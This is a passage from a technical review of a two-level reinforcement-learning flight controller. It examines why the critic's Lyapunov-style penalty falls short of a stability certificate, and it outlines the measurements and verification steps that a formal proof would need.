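The critic doesn't quite meet the definition of V either, because a Lyapunov function for tracking should be zero whenever the vehicle is on the reference. The higher-level critic takes both α and e as inputs, so its output at zero error can vary with α. The cost is also positive at zero error when α is non-zero, because holding a non-zero angle requires a non-zero pitch rate.

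### Slight improvements in simulation

Li and van Kampen first compare the higher-level agent with and without the penalty. Both follow the reference, but with λ = 500 the error in α is slightly smaller between 5 and 10 seconds, and the critic's output falls slightly faster. Early in training, V rises in both because the gains are still too low to keep up with the reference.

The second comparison keeps λ = 500 for the higher-level agent and raises the lower-level weight from 0 to 0.1. With the higher weight, the pitch-rate error is smaller and smoother between 20 and 40 seconds. But the higher-level agents generated slightly different pitch-rate commands in the two runs, so the lower-level agents did not have the same task. The lower-level V even peaked higher with the penalty. The paper recommends using identical commands in future comparisons, and reports no repeated runs to show how much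 the results vary by chance.

The authors call the improvement in the higher-level V marginal and offer two explanations:

- The penalty on changes in the action discourages the larger actions that would lower V faster. The companion paper supports this. In its tests with altered aerodynamics, the controller with the strongest smoothing of the deflection had an average error of 0.28°, compared with 0.05° for a less restricted one.
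- Near zero error, the gradient of V is so small that changing λ makes little difference. A very large λ may instead make training overshoot the best policy and raise V.

The overlap between the penalty and the existing cost is probably a third reason.

### Why the penalty is not a certificate

The paper gives no values for ε, τ or the Lipschitz constants, so no one can tell whether the original inequality holds anywhere. The objective sums the penalty over a grid, but the update rules in the appendix use only the current state. Training therefore mainly affects states near the path the vehicle follows.

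Even on a full grid, a low total penalty would not guarantee that V falls at every state. Suppose one policy changes V by −0.5 at one state and +0.1 at another, while a second policy changes it by −0.1 at both. The first policy has the lower total, −0.4 against −0.2, although V rises at one state. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore rely on the grid check after training rather than the penalty.

Penalising only the violations would favour the second policy in this example. Hasanzadeh, Kargarian and Farasat (2026) use such a penalty in *Dynamic Quantum-Assisted Co-Design of Controller and Lyapunov Candidate Parameters for Nonlinear Systems*. They sample states, square any violation of the decrease condition, and adjust the controller and V together at regular intervals. They state that penalties at sampled states neither ensure that the conditions hold nor establish stability over a continuous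 region or across parameter updates.

Parameter updates are a problem for the flight controller too, because the critic keeps learning. If V = θe² and training halves θ, V halves even though the tracking error e stays the same, so a falling critic output is not by itself evidence of convergence. Osinenko avoids this problem by including the parameter changes in the decrease constraint and keeping V above a fixed bound, as the previous section described, but Li and van Kampen do neither.

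The companion paper's convergence theorem is about the networks' weights, which eventually stay within some distance of locally optimal values if the learning rates are small enough. According to the paper, the limits on the learning rates are hard to verify for a two-level controller with a filter. Bounded weights also don't imply a stable vehicle, since a fixed policy has bounded weights and can still be unstable.

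### Measurements and checks for a certificate

A proof would require the following steps:

1. Freeze both policies and V. If learning continues, repeat the proof after each change.
2. Include every variable that affects the next state. Besides α and q, these are the actual deflection, two filter variables, and the reference and its rate of change, which makes seven. The actuator has a time constant of 0.005 seconds, so it completes only 18% of a commanded change within one period.
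3. Choose a V that is zero on the reference, and give the policy the reference's rate of change. Otherwise, aim for practical stability and calculate how large the remaining error can be.
4. Bound the model error over the whole region, using known limits on the aerodynamic coefficients and the sensor error. The incremental model is unsuitable here because it is valid only near the latest measurement.
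5. Prove that V falls by more than the margin at every state in a sublevel set where α stays within 20°, except in a small neighbourhood of the reference. Then prove that the state cannot escape after entering that neighbourhood.

In the companion paper, Li and van Kampen freeze the policies after 40 seconds of training and test them with aerodynamic coefficients that are off by up to 30%. The controllers track the reference in all seven scenarios shown. This is useful evidence of robustness, but only for those seven trajectories.

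More tests of this kind would still not rule out failures. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) contrasts statistical guarantees, which allow a small share of violations, with Lipschitz-based ones, which exclude them. The method in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) is also meant to exclude violations, for functions that certify safe sets. It divides the safe set into layers so that each can have its own sampling density.

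A uniform grid would be impractical for the flight controller. If the tracking error shrinks at a rate of 10 per second, V = |e| falls by only 1% in a 0.001-second period. Since L_Δ is at least about 2, τ would have to be below 0.5% of the error, and the grid would have to cover seven dimensions. An exact verifier is more realistic, because each network in the companion paper has only seven hidden neurons. The system would still have seven state variables, one more than the largest that Wu and colleagues certified.

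The engineer can also choose a V other than the critic. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* shows that an ordinary norm can satisfy its conditions and establish practical stability. These conditions require V to fall within some period of time rather than at every step, and the method checks them on trajectories. For the flight controller, V could be the distance from the desired motion, with the filter and actuator states included.
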